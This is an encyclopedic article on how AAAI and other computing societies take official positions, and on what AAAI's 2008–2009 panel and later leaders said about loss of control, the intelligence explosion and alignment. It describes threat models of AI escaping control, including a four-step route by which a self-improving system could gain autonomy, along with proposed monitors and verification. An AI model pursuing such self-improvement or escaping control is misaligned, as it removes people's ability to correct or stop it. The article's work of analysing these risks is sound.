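# Official positions of AAAI and other computing societies on long-term AI risk

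## How computing societies take positions, and what counts as long-term AI risk

Computing societies are membership bodies for people who study, build or work with computers. They run conferences, publish journals, set professional standards and advise governments. Since 2008, several of them, or groups working under their names, have addressed whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel in 2008–2009 that judged loss of control unlikely, and a second panel whose 2025 report discussed present and future risks together. Three broader societies, ACM, IEEE and BCS, have published their own texts on AI. Separately, Stanford University hosts the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), whose panels reported in 2016, 2021 and 2026.

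These texts differ in authority. Some state the official position of a whole society, while others represent only the people who signed them. A claim about what "AAAI" or "computer scientists" believe may rest on either kind.

### The four societies

AAAI is a nonprofit scientific society for AI research, founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission is to "advance and integrate safe and responsible AI to benefit society". Its members are AI professionals and students. They elect most of the voting members of the Executive Council, which acts for the association.

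The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers computing as a whole and has about 100,000 members, according to ACM's *Key Issues and Resources*. It is governed by its Council, and a separate Technology Policy Council oversees the committees that deal with governments in the United States and Europe for ACM.

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional society for engineers that also writes technical standards. Its Board of Directors speaks for the whole membership, and its technical and regional units may speak on their own behalf within limits.

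BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is still called the British Computer Society in its charter. It has worked since 1957 to raise professional standards in computing and reports 70,000 members in 150 countries. It is a charity governed by its Trustee Board.

### What the terms mean

Long-term AI risk is the possibility that AI much more capable than today's causes catastrophic or irreversible harm to humanity, including by escaping human control. "Long-term" refers to the AI's capability rather than a date, so the term applies whether such a system is two years away or fifty. What counts as "more capable than today's" also changes over time, since AI was far weaker in 2009 than in 2026. The term excludes harms that existing systems already cause, such as biased recommendations or invasions of privacy, however serious.

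Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. It is only one route to catastrophe, because a government or a terrorist group could also do enormous damage with a powerful system that obeyed every instruction. A panel that thinks loss of control is unlikely has therefore not ruled out long-term AI risk as a whole.

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of AI designs a better one, at growing speed. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about it under that name, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later wrote of an AI "singularity". AAAI cited both men in the charge to its 2008–2009 panel and asked the panel to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

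AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and small changes in wording can greatly change what qualifies. Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), an interview with AAAI's executive director, describes AGI in its list of topics as human-level ability across "many" tasks, which is easier to reach than "most". The 2008 charge was looser still, referring to human-level abilities "along a variety of dimensions". Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it exceeds people at only one task.

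Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. It differs from control, which is people's ability to stop the system or switch it off. An aligned system would go on doing what people want even if nobody could switch it off, and operators who can still stop a misaligned system might prevent it from doing lasting harm.

### The kinds of text, and who must approve them

An official position is a text that a society's governing body, or an authorized committee, adopts in the society's name. Several other kinds of text also carry a society's name. The table lists all of these kinds in order, starting with those that commit a society most.

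| Kind of text | Who approves it | Whose view it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution or position statement of the governing body | AAAI's Executive Council, ACM's Council, IEEE's Board of Directors or BCS's Trustee Board | The society's |
| Policy committee's statement | The committee's leaders, usually with a check from higher up | The committee's, under the society's name |
| Code of ethics or technical standard | The governing body or a standards board | The society's, on how members should act or products should work |
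| Report of a president's panel | The panel itself | The panel members' |
| Letter signed by officers | The signatories | The signatories' |
| Survey of members | Nobody | The respondents' |

AAAI's bylaws set a low procedural bar for passing a resolution. They place all corporate powers under the direction of the Executive Council. The president, president-elect, past president, secretary-treasurer and twelve councilors have votes on the Council, and the members elect four councilors each year. Six committee chairs also sit on the Council but have no vote in that capacity. When a majority of the authorised councilors is present, a majority of those present can act for the Council. About five percent of the members can also call a special meeting, where a majority vote counts as the act of the members. Students cannot vote.

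AAAI's president has wide executive duties, but the bylaws do not list adopting positions for the association among them. The Council could delegate that power. The bylaws also bar AAAI from supporting political candidates and from devoting a substantial part of its work to trying to influence legislation. Neither restriction would prevent the Council from stating a view on whether advanced AI could escape human control.

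IEEE has the most detailed rules of the four. According to IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026), the Board of Directors approves position statements on behalf of the global membership. Under an older, undated edition of IEEE's policy manual, units may not contradict a Board statement, and individual members may not claim to speak for IEEE on public policy without authorisation. Under the same manual, where no broad consensus exists, IEEE should normally refrain from taking a position unless the text acknowledges the contrary views of any significant minority. It can instead publish a white paper, which explains technical options and their risks but recommends none of them. AI catastrophe divides researchers, so a society following this consensus rule would tend to stay silent or publish a white paper, and its silence would be poor evidence that its members were unconcerned.

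Under the same edition, most position statements expire at the end of the year in which they turn three, unless IEEE renews them. One example, unrelated to AI, is IEEE's *Universal Access to the Internet* (2026), which the Board approved in 2016 and renewed in 2018, 2021 and January 2026. The gap after 2021 exceeds the three-year limit, so either the rule has changed or the statement lapsed for a time.

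Policy committees work faster and with fewer people. Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee drafts a statement, the full committee reviews it and comments, and the committee's executive committee and ACM's management give final approval. ACM's Council does not vote on the statement, but ACM's *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery* make every committee subject to instructions from the Council and from ACM's Executive Committee. The bylaws also let ACM put questions about its "public position" to the whole membership, either by inviting views for 30 days or by holding a ballot. A committee statement is therefore issued in ACM's name with its management's consent, but it does not record the views of ACM's 100,000 members.

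IEEE similarly requires a unit's governing body to approve the unit's statement and a central group, the Global Policy Caucus, to review it. The older manual also required a disclaimer that the unit's positions "do not necessarily reflect the views of IEEE or its other Organizational Units".

BCS's rules make it harder to tell which statements are official positions. Members of its boards and committees act on authority delegated by the Trustee Board, and BCS (2015) requires them to serve the society's charitable purpose of promoting computing and public knowledge of it. The schedule of these duties contains no procedure for approving a public statement. Under the *Members' Regulations*, the elected Council represents the membership, elects the president and four of the trustees, and advises the Trustee Board, but these roles do not settle the matter either. Readers therefore have to judge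 the standing of a BCS text by which group issued it.

Codes and standards bind in a different sense, because they are rules for what people should do. ACM's Code of Ethics is one of the society's bylaws, so it carries more weight than any committee statement and is an exception to the order in the table. ACM treats violations as inconsistent with membership. However, the principles are general and don't refer to any particular technology. They say that members should avoid harm and should evaluate computer systems thoroughly, "including analysis of possible risks".

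IEEE SA, the institute's standards association, has its own governing body. For technical standards, the *IEEE-SA Standards Board Bylaws* require a board to check that a proposal meets the formal requirements and that its drafters have reached consensus. IEEE SA's *Global Progress through Technology, Standards, and Policy* lists a resolution in which the governing body endorsed the work of an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. The resolution is a formal position on AI, but it comes from one unit of IEEE, not from IEEE's Board of Directors.

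Panels, letters and surveys don't require a vote by a governing body. For a presidential panel, a society's president chooses a group of researchers to study a question. AAAI's bylaws let the president set up study committees with the consent of the Executive Committee (the four officers). The study committees may make recommendations to the Council.

Letters are even further from being official positions. In 2023, nineteen current, former and incoming presidents of AAAI signed a letter about managing progress in AI, adding that the views were their own and not necessarily those of their institutions. They also urged "the AAAI and its members" to expand work on safety, so they were addressing the association rather than speaking for it.

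Surveys can reach far more people than a panel, but nobody adopts the results as an official position. AAAI (2025) ran a questionnaire for its second panel that drew 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, and just over half came from North America. Respondents could skip topics, and slightly more than 55% answered the questions on AI reasoning, for example. Each percentage therefore describes only the people who chose to answer that part of the survey.

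### The disclaimer in the 2025 AAAI report

The second panel's report includes a one-sentence disclaimer, on its own page, that the findings "are opinions of the panel members" and "do not represent the opinion of ...". The report lists the panel's 25 members with their employers, which include IBM, Microsoft, Sony and universities in North America, Europe and Asia. Francesca Rossi, the AAAI president who convened the panel, worked at IBM Research, and the disclaimer makes clear that the report does not represent IBM's view.

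The disclaimer does not name AAAI. Its phrase "institutions or companies" most naturally refers to the affiliations printed on the following page, though it could also include AAAI, since Rossi was its president and several other panelists had held the office before her. If the phrase covers only the printed affiliations, the disclaimer leaves open whether AAAI endorses the findings. The wording that IEEE requires its units to use avoids this ambiguity by naming the parent body.

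AAAI plainly sponsored the report. Its name is in the title, and its staff prepared and delivered the survey. Its executive director, Meredith Ellison, told Association Adviser that she and Rossi had worked together on potential topics and panel members, and that AAAI planned to add chapters. But Rossi's introduction to the report describes a president inviting colleagues to take part and mentions no vote of the Executive Council. Under the bylaws, a group that studies issues at the president's request can advise the Council, but its advice becomes AAAI's position only if the Council, or a body with the Council's authority, adopts it. The findings can therefore be attributed to a panel convened by AAAI's president, but the report doesn't show that AAAI itself holds them.

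The disclaimer about "panel members" also does not cover the opinions of the fifteen additional contributors who worked on particular chapters without belonging to the panel. They included Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig, two prominent AI researchers who contributed to the chapter on AGI. The disclaimer also leaves unclear whether all 25 members agreed with every finding, or whether some findings mainly reflect the views of those who led the relevant chapter.

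### Has AAAI's Council ever adopted a resolution on catastrophic risk?

A targeted web search in December 2026 found no such resolution. The menu on AAAI's website lists the two presidential panels and two policy reports from 1994 and 1995, but has no heading for resolutions. AAAI's home page that month featured the 2025 panel.

The search did not cover the Council's minutes, the association's news pages in *AI Magazine*, or recent press coverage. The minutes matter most because the Council can act without meeting if every member consents in writing, and that consent is filed with the minutes. The bylaws let AAAI members inspect these records for a proper purpose, but give outsiders no such right. Still, a council that had voted on such a contested question would have had good reason to publicise the result, so AAAI has probably never taken an official position on catastrophic AI risk, though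 only the minutes could settle the question.

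## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009, which judged loss of control unlikely

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, commissioned a study of how AI might affect society over the long term. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, and 23 other researchers took part. Horvitz and Selman summarised the results in an interim report in August 2009. The panel as a whole was sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale or that an intelligence explosion would occur.

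Horvitz said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that AAAI would sooner or later have to offer some assessment, because technologists and others were voicing more and more concern about intelligent machines. He compared the ideas of some technologists to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

### Mandate, members and meetings

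Under the terms of reference on AAAI's website, the panel was to respond to fears about loss of control and consider what AI might achieve and when, including the prospect of machines that surpass human intelligence. It was also to study economic, legal and ethical effects, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. AAAI promised a report on the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety.

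The 25 participants included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. Horvitz and Selman described the panelists as leading AI researchers, and the group was well qualified to judge what AI could do at the time. It had less expertise in other parts of its mandate. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody from machine ethics, the study of how machines might make moral decisions, had attended. Both men worked in that field and had just published a book on it. The panel also did not include Vernor Vinge or Ray Kurzweil, the best-known living proponents of the ideas under review. Kurzweil, an inventor, had popularised the "singularity" as a hopeful prospect.

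The panelists talked by email and phone for several months, then met in private at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009, while The New York Times put it on 25 February. AAAI's date is probably right, since it organised the meeting. A photo caption on AAAI's page names 19 people at the meeting, so some of the 25 panelists may have contributed only remotely.

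Panelists first discussed the work with other scientists in July 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. IJCAI's programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists a one-hour session on 15 July, where six panelists were to join Horvitz and Selman. The six included two of the three subgroup chairs, but not David McAllester, who led the subgroup on loss of control.

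### What the three subgroups concluded

McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control, which examined what the public, science-fiction writers and futurists expected of AI. In AAAI's interim report, Horvitz and Selman wrote that these groups tended to dwell on utopia or catastrophe and to overlook the many ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. Their examples were Kurzweil's singularity for utopia, and novels and films about runaway robots for catastrophe. They observed that both visions often assume people lose control of the machines they create.

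The panelists reviewed both earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and attempts to set rules of behaviour for autonomous systems, which Horvitz and Selman likened to the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. They expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The term "large-scale" does not rule out smaller failures, such as a medical system that acts in ways its operators did not foresee, which the panel took seriously as a legal problem.

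Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired the subgroup on shorter-term challenges. The discussion there produced concrete proposals:

- AI methods could protect people's privacy while still letting companies personalise their services.
- Systems could work with people on shared tasks and pass control back and forth smoothly.
- Machines could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties.

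The panelists also worried about criminals and hostile governments. They imagined malicious software that would study a person or organisation over a long period, using many sources of information, and then secretly do costly damage. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but the panelists could picture how one would work and wanted research on defences, including cryptography and intrusion detection, to begin before any evidence of such crimes appeared.

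This subgroup's scope seems to have narrowed. AAAI's website calls it "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the interim report uses only "Shorter-Term Challenges" and gives no dates for any advance. The panel therefore published no answer to the mandate's question about when AI might match or surpass people.

David Waltz of Columbia University chaired the subgroup on ethical and legal issues. Its members considered systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or a military target. They asked whether existing law was adequate, and in particular who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly that nobody had foreseen. They also discussed machines that imitate emotion. Horvitz had recently demonstrated one, a voice system that asked patients about their symptoms and expressed sympathy. The subgroup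 saw value in more research and in bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, the kinds of expert that Wallach and Allen had found missing. The interim report takes no position on whether machines should select military targets, but according to The New York Times, the researchers agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would.

### The panel's reasons for calm

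The panelists knew the history of their field, which in 2009 gave little support for talk of runaway machines. AI research was more than fifty years old and had repeatedly fallen short of its early hopes. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Programs could play chess at grandmaster level and robots could drive a car, but each did only one job. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that robots could not really see or hear, and that even Stanley, a celebrated self-driving car of 2005, had driven around "blind". In a later radio interview, Horvitz said that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747.

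Panelists also distrusted the source of the warnings. Selman recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and struck the panel as too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. The general feeling was that AI called for careful study but not urgent action. This distrust was partly reasonable, since people who build a technology usually understand its limits better than novelists do, but some of the worried outsiders had technical backgrounds. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Bill Joy, who found the prospect plausible and unnerving, had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems.

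Researchers could work on the nearer problems by improving existing methods for protecting privacy and detecting intruders. They had no comparable starting point for an intelligence explosion, which some panelists thought still needed a better definition. Exaggerated fear could also draw attention away from uses of AI in healthcare, transport and education.

This advice was reasonable even for someone who took loss of control seriously. A system that can explain its goals, report its uncertainty and hand a task back to a person is easier to supervise, and researchers could start work on such systems immediately. The panel could therefore recommend useful work without settling how likely a catastrophe was.

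### Why the comparison with 1975 held only in part

Asilomar was already famous for a 1975 meeting where biologists discussed recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists worried about biological hazards had halted some experiments before the meeting, which led to guidelines that allowed the research to continue. Paul Berg, who organised it and later received a Nobel Prize, told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before opinions harden. He thought the debate over genetically modified food showed what happens when they wait too long.

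Horvitz and Selman wrote that they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also welcomed the symbolism of scientists taking responsibility for their work, and wanted to produce a report as crisp and easy to digest as the one from the 1975 meeting there, but they saw no further similarity between the two meetings.

They gave the pace of research as the main difference. In 1975, biologists had only recently learned to modify genetic material, the field was moving fast, and a moratorium had just interrupted the work. AI in 2009 had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and no single breakthrough had prompted the panel's meeting.

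Horvitz and Selman acknowledged that companies and others were putting AI to practical use faster, that people were relying more on automation, and that toolkits would soon give sophisticated methods to developers outside research. They also described growing public interest in radical outcomes. Some panelists thought that mainly non-experts felt a sense of urgency, and the report mentions Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

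Selman's slides add two differences. The DNA experiments had posed immediate risks to the researchers and the population, and physical containment largely addressed those risks. AI offered no similar remedy. Selman thought that AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, because self-driving cars and automated trading need it too.

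Selman's point that AI would be hard to contain in a laboratory would hold even if progress sped up, unlike the argument from slow progress. But this difficulty limits the available remedies without making the danger less likely, and it could be a reason to prepare earlier. The New York Times mentioned one idea in the spirit of the 1975 Asilomar conference, that some AI research might take place in a high-security laboratory, but the idea does not appear in the interim report.

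### Reassurance for the public, research for the field

Horvitz and Selman reported two kinds of recommendation about loss of control, one of which concerned the public. The group suggested telling people and organisations outside AI about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also suggested that scientists describe the benefits of AI and draw attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

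The panelists also shared a sense that scientists needed better ways to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to reduce surprises. Verification means establishing in advance what a system can and cannot do. For a simple program, an engineer may be able to prove that a forbidden action never occurs. This is much harder when a system learns or acts in the open world, because nobody can list every situation it will meet. Selman's slides describe two possible safeguards, provable constraints on behaviour and separate AI modules that monitor a running system.

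Some panelists also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and to distinguish classes of it. The term can cover machines that improve themselves within days or over decades, and that improve without limit or soon reach a ceiling. Horvitz and Selman expected technical work on these variants to clarify how likely each was and what risks it carried.

The two recommendations are awkward together because the panel advised scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, while some of its members wanted research to help establish how likely they were. A defender could reply that people are often confident that something is improbable before they can define it exactly, as many are about perpetual motion. But a well-tested physical law rules out perpetual motion, and the interim report contains nothing comparable about intelligence explosions.

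### How much argument the interim report contains

The report is only a few pages long and gives little reasoning for its opinion on the intelligence explosion. It gives no probabilities or time period. "Low likelihood" could mean one chance in twenty over a century or one in a million over a decade. Most people would want precautions against the first and ignore the second, so the phrase gives policymakers little guidance.

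The report also does not address Good's argument directly, although the terms of reference named him. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and Good concluded that they would leave human intelligence far behind.

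A sceptic can object to this argument that perhaps nobody will ever build the first ultraintelligent machine, or not for centuries. Another objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so that the process slows down and stops. A reader commenting on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Singularity* (2009) put this second objection mathematically, pointing out that a sequence of numbers can keep rising without ever passing a finite limit, as 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never reaches 1. Horvitz and Selman did not say which step of the argument the panel rejected.

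A sceptic's reason for doubting the singularity determines what should change their mind. Fortnow doubted it because he believed that human self-awareness and reasoning go beyond anything a machine can achieve, and faster progress in AI would not necessarily weaken that belief. Someone who doubted it because progress had been slow should become less doubtful if progress sped up. The interim report mentions slow progress only when comparing AI with recombinant DNA, but this is the closest it comes to explaining the panel's scepticism. If slow progress was the main reason, the panel's conclusion depended on the state of AI in 2009.

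In online discussions in 2010, readers who worried about AI risk complained that they could find nothing from the panel that justified its position. One prominent critic suspected that the panelists had exchanged quick impressions without breaking the problem into parts. Another participant defended the panel, arguing that eminent researchers had reviewed the subject and that their disagreement with the worried readers was itself a reason for those readers to reconsider. He added that the critic had neither published his own case in a standard academic form nor asked the panelists for their reasons.

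The panel's scepticism is good evidence of what prominent AI researchers thought in 2009, and their expertise gives it some weight. But without the panel's reasoning, outsiders could not check whether the panelists had found a flaw in Good's argument or had simply judged it far-fetched.

Readers in 2010 also asked whether a panel of AI researchers could be impartial, since agreeing with public fears might have threatened their funding. No direct evidence shows that this influenced anyone, but concern about such effects existed in the same circle a few years later. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz's slides for a 2015 conference, included the question of whether anxiety about loss of control might shut down important research.

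### The subgroup chair who disagreed

McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on loss of control, did not share the panel's scepticism. Fortnow reported that McAllester told him the singularity would definitely happen, possibly within a couple of decades. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and would notice the change when automated help systems became truly helpful. What he called the "AI chain reaction" would come later, when a computer improves itself and the improved version then improves itself again. He thought computers would need this chain reaction before they could do everything people can.

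The essay *AI Researchers On AI Risk* collects other statements by McAllester. He told a Pittsburgh newspaper that machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves, and called the result an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He wrote on his blog that nobody could predict when AI would reach human level, and quoted an estimate of five to five hundred years by John McCarthy, a founder of AI. Given that uncertainty, McAllester thought it prudent to study how to make advanced AI friendly to people. He expected early general AI to be safe, which would give researchers a chance to test their methods before more dangerous systems arrived. Much later, he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

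One of the readers who had looked for the panel's reasoning wrote to ask McAllester about it. McAllester replied that many people had supported the report's wording, but he himself thought that an AI chain reaction in the next few decades "should not be dismissed". He said he was trying his hardest to bring one about.

McAllester's reply supports the claim that scepticism was widespread on the panel, but it also shows that the interim report left out a significant disagreement. The phrase "overall skepticism" allows for dissenters, but the report does not mention that one of them had led the relevant subgroup. Horvitz was also less certain than the report suggests. When he was asked in the same radio interview whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said that views had been mixed and that he had "mixed feelings" himself.

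Grosz's slides had a different emphasis. Under the panel's findings, she listed differences of opinion within the AI community about loss of control and about dystopian or utopian futures. She also listed technical surprises that might cause a jump in capabilities, such as deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Grosz was describing the study six years later, in 2015, after deep learning had transformed the field, so hindsight may have shaped her summary. Still, her version fits what McAllester and Horvitz said better than the interim report does.

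### How the press reported the study

Most people first heard of the panel from John Markoff's story in The New York Times on 25 July 2009, before the interim report came out. Its headline was about scientists worrying that machines might outsmart people. Markoff described a group of researchers who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control.

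Later in the article, Markoff's account was closer to what Horvitz and Selman would publish. He reported that the researchers generally discounted the idea of highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. He wrote that they had paid particular attention to criminal uses of AI, such as speech software that could pass for a human being, and had discussed the loss of jobs to automation. Mitchell told him that the meeting had changed his thinking. He had gone in very optimistic about AI and convinced that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, but came out wanting to speak more about these issues, especially the vast amounts of data collected on people's personal lives.

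Readers of Markoff's article took away opposite impressions. Fortnow thought it read a bit like bad science fiction about computers that get too smart. Another blog post, *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), concluded that the panel had dealt with near-term issues rather than superhuman AI, and that the conference was uninteresting. Two weeks later, its author saw the terms of reference on AAAI's website and wrote that he was impressed, and that the official mission was "more ambitious" than Markoff's article had implied.

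The article's headline and opening suggested more alarm about loss of control than the panel felt. Its list of topics made the study look narrower than its mandate, which also covered machines that surpass human intelligence and possible rules for research. The interim report corrected the impression of alarm but did little to show how the panel had handled the broader mandate.

### The final report that never appeared

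In July 2009 The New York Times wrote that a report from the meeting was expected later that year. Horvitz and Selman called their August text an interim report and wrote that the final report had not yet come out. The abstract still contained that statement when the book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim report in 2012. In 2015 Grosz referred her audience to AAAI's web page for the study report. A 2026 copy of that page links to the chairs' report, the slides from the July 2009 briefing and the New York Times article, but not to a final report.

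AAAI almost certainly never published a full report from the panel, so the most detailed public account of its views is a short summary by its two chairs. The summary does not mention a vote, and the panel's other 23 members did not sign it. AAAI's members and Executive Council were even less involved, so the summary is weak evidence of what the association as a whole believed.

The 2012 book printed two replies alongside the report. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the text reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that one might come before long, and that work inspired by the brain, including deep learning, was a promising route. He concluded that researchers should assume human-level AI was possible and start asking how long people could control it. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might one day prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

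Arel had found a weakness in the argument from slow progress. A field's past pace is a poor guide to its future if a single advance can change that pace. Selman later acknowledged that researchers had not predicted the success of deep learning. That success removed much of the reassurance the panel had drawn from AI's disappointing history, though it did not prove that an intelligence explosion would follow.

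Vinge, one of the best-known proponents of the singularity, gave a friendlier reply. He did not dispute the panel's scepticism about it, though his own writing had helped to prompt the study. He agreed that AI research was only one part of a much larger effort, because demand for better computing came from almost everywhere. He considered better collaboration between people and machines, along with continued discussion, the most important practical step towards a good outcome, and the panel wanted much the same work done.

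Grosz recalled that the panelists saw clear value in repeating the exercise. Horvitz pursued the idea with AI100, which grew out of the panel.

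## AAAI leaders who called for research without alarm, 2015–2023

Warnings about AI reached a wider public in 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that conscious machines could "spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told students that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Horvitz disagreed, saying of a long-term loss of control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," according to the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*.

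Horvitz still wanted researchers to study the possibility, and so did several other AAAI presidents. Between 2015 and 2023 they put their names to texts that treated long-term risk as a proper research subject but did not ask anyone to stop or slow AI research.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, already held this view in spring 2014, the year he became AAAI's president. *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), interview notes from the charity evaluator GiveWell, records that he saw no evidence that runaway self-improvement was likely, though he did not rule it out. One of his reasons was that CALO, a military-funded digital assistant he had worked on that learned from experience, could run for only about a week before it ran out of disk space. Dietterich had served on the 2008–2009 panel, which he found interesting but thought had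 produced few concrete results. He thought that grants would draw academics into safety research, which funding agencies valued less than work on making AI more capable.

### Five near-term risks and a distant one

Dietterich and Horvitz published a first version of their views in January 2015, on the blog of a consortium that promotes long-range computing research. The revised version appeared that October in *Communications of the ACM*, ACM's magazine. There Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, asked computer scientists to concentrate on five classes of risk:

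- **Bugs.** AI software contains errors like any other software, and systems that learn may behave badly in situations nobody foresaw. One remedy is a second process that watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong.
- **Cyberattacks.** An attacker could change a system's behaviour by tampering with its training data or with the preferences its designers gave it.
- **The "Sorcerer's Apprentice".** A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 mph. AI systems therefore need to work out what people intend, and to ask when they are unsure.
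- **Shared autonomy.** Airline accidents have happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding the situation. Other systems that pass control between people and machines could fail in the same way.
- **Socioeconomic effects.** Automation may change which jobs exist and who receives the wealth, and computer scientists cannot settle those questions alone.

Dietterich and Horvitz saw many stories about out-of-control superintelligence as variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, with people failing to instruct a machine correctly. On this view, alignment is a problem for existing products as well as those of the distant future.

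They also distinguished loss of control from superintelligence, writing that an autonomous system with access to weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". They wanted scientists to investigate loss of control by any route, even if they judged the risk "very small and far in the future", and to develop safety practices if the risk proved significant.

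The October article was more open to long-term risk than the January version or Dietterich's remarks in March. The January version, quoted in a thread on the forum LessWrong now titled *(misleading title removed)*, placed AI doomsday scenarios closer to science fiction than to fact. In a March interview reported in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), Dietterich made a similar remark about machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate people, and he welcomed Musk's $10 million gift for safety research. The October article left out the comparison with science fiction and called for "deeper study" of superintelligence.

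### The argument from computational complexity

The 2009 panel had not explained which step of the intelligence explosion it rejected. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that such an explosion conflicts with what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They conceded that nobody had explored the question formally in any depth, and that self-designing systems might make significant jumps in ability.

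The article makes this argument in one sentence, but Dietterich (2015) set it out in full in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the website Edge. Many important reasoning problems, such as finding the best strategy in a game, are "NP-hard". As far as anyone knows, the computation needed to solve such a problem grows exponentially with its size. If each extra item doubles the work, ten extra items multiply it by 1,024, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Speed alone therefore helps little, and further progress depends on finding structure in the problem that allows a shortcut.

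Dietterich concluded that an intelligence explosion would require a system to repeat four steps:

1. It runs experiments on the world, because pure reasoning rarely produces new scientific knowledge.
2. It discovers structures that let it avoid the exponential cost of reasoning.
3. It uses those discoveries to design new hardware and algorithms.
4. It gives the new machines the autonomy and resources to repeat the process.

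He thought steps 1 and 3 were already feasible. Complexity is an obstacle at step 2, but he did not count on it to prevent an explosion, since few engineers would claim that their research had reached its limits. He thought step 3 could be regulated, but that the regulation would be hard to enforce. He considered step 4 the dangerous one and knew of no system that had taken it. He proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer could give its creations and refusing autonomy to systems that people cannot understand or control. He therefore favoured restricting what people allow AI systems to do rather than restricting research.

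The essay makes a better case than the article because it does not overstate what complexity theory can prove. NP-hardness concerns how much computation it takes to solve every case of a problem exactly. People get by with good solutions to typical cases, and a machine could do this far better than people do, even if solving every case exactly still took exponential time. Complexity is a reason to expect self-improvement to get harder as it continues, but it does not show that the process would stop near the human level.

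### Whether Dietterich and Horvitz wrote for AAAI

Dietterich was AAAI's president when both versions appeared. Horvitz had been president from 2007 to 2009 and still sat on the association's Strategic Planning Board and its Committee on Ethics in AI. The blog identified them as AAAI's current and former presidents, and the magazine listed their AAAI roles in its author notes.

Even so, they were expressing their own views. *Communications of the ACM* labelled the piece a "Viewpoint", and the two men kept the copyright. They wrote "we believe" and never claimed that AAAI had adopted their conclusions. ACM also took no position by printing the column.

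### A research agenda in AAAI's magazine

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, organised an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue, along with an accompanying paper that gave examples of such research. The paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), divided the technical work into four areas. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey was then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

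| Area | What the engineer asks | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its formal requirements | Proving that a system stays safe as it repeatedly modifies itself |
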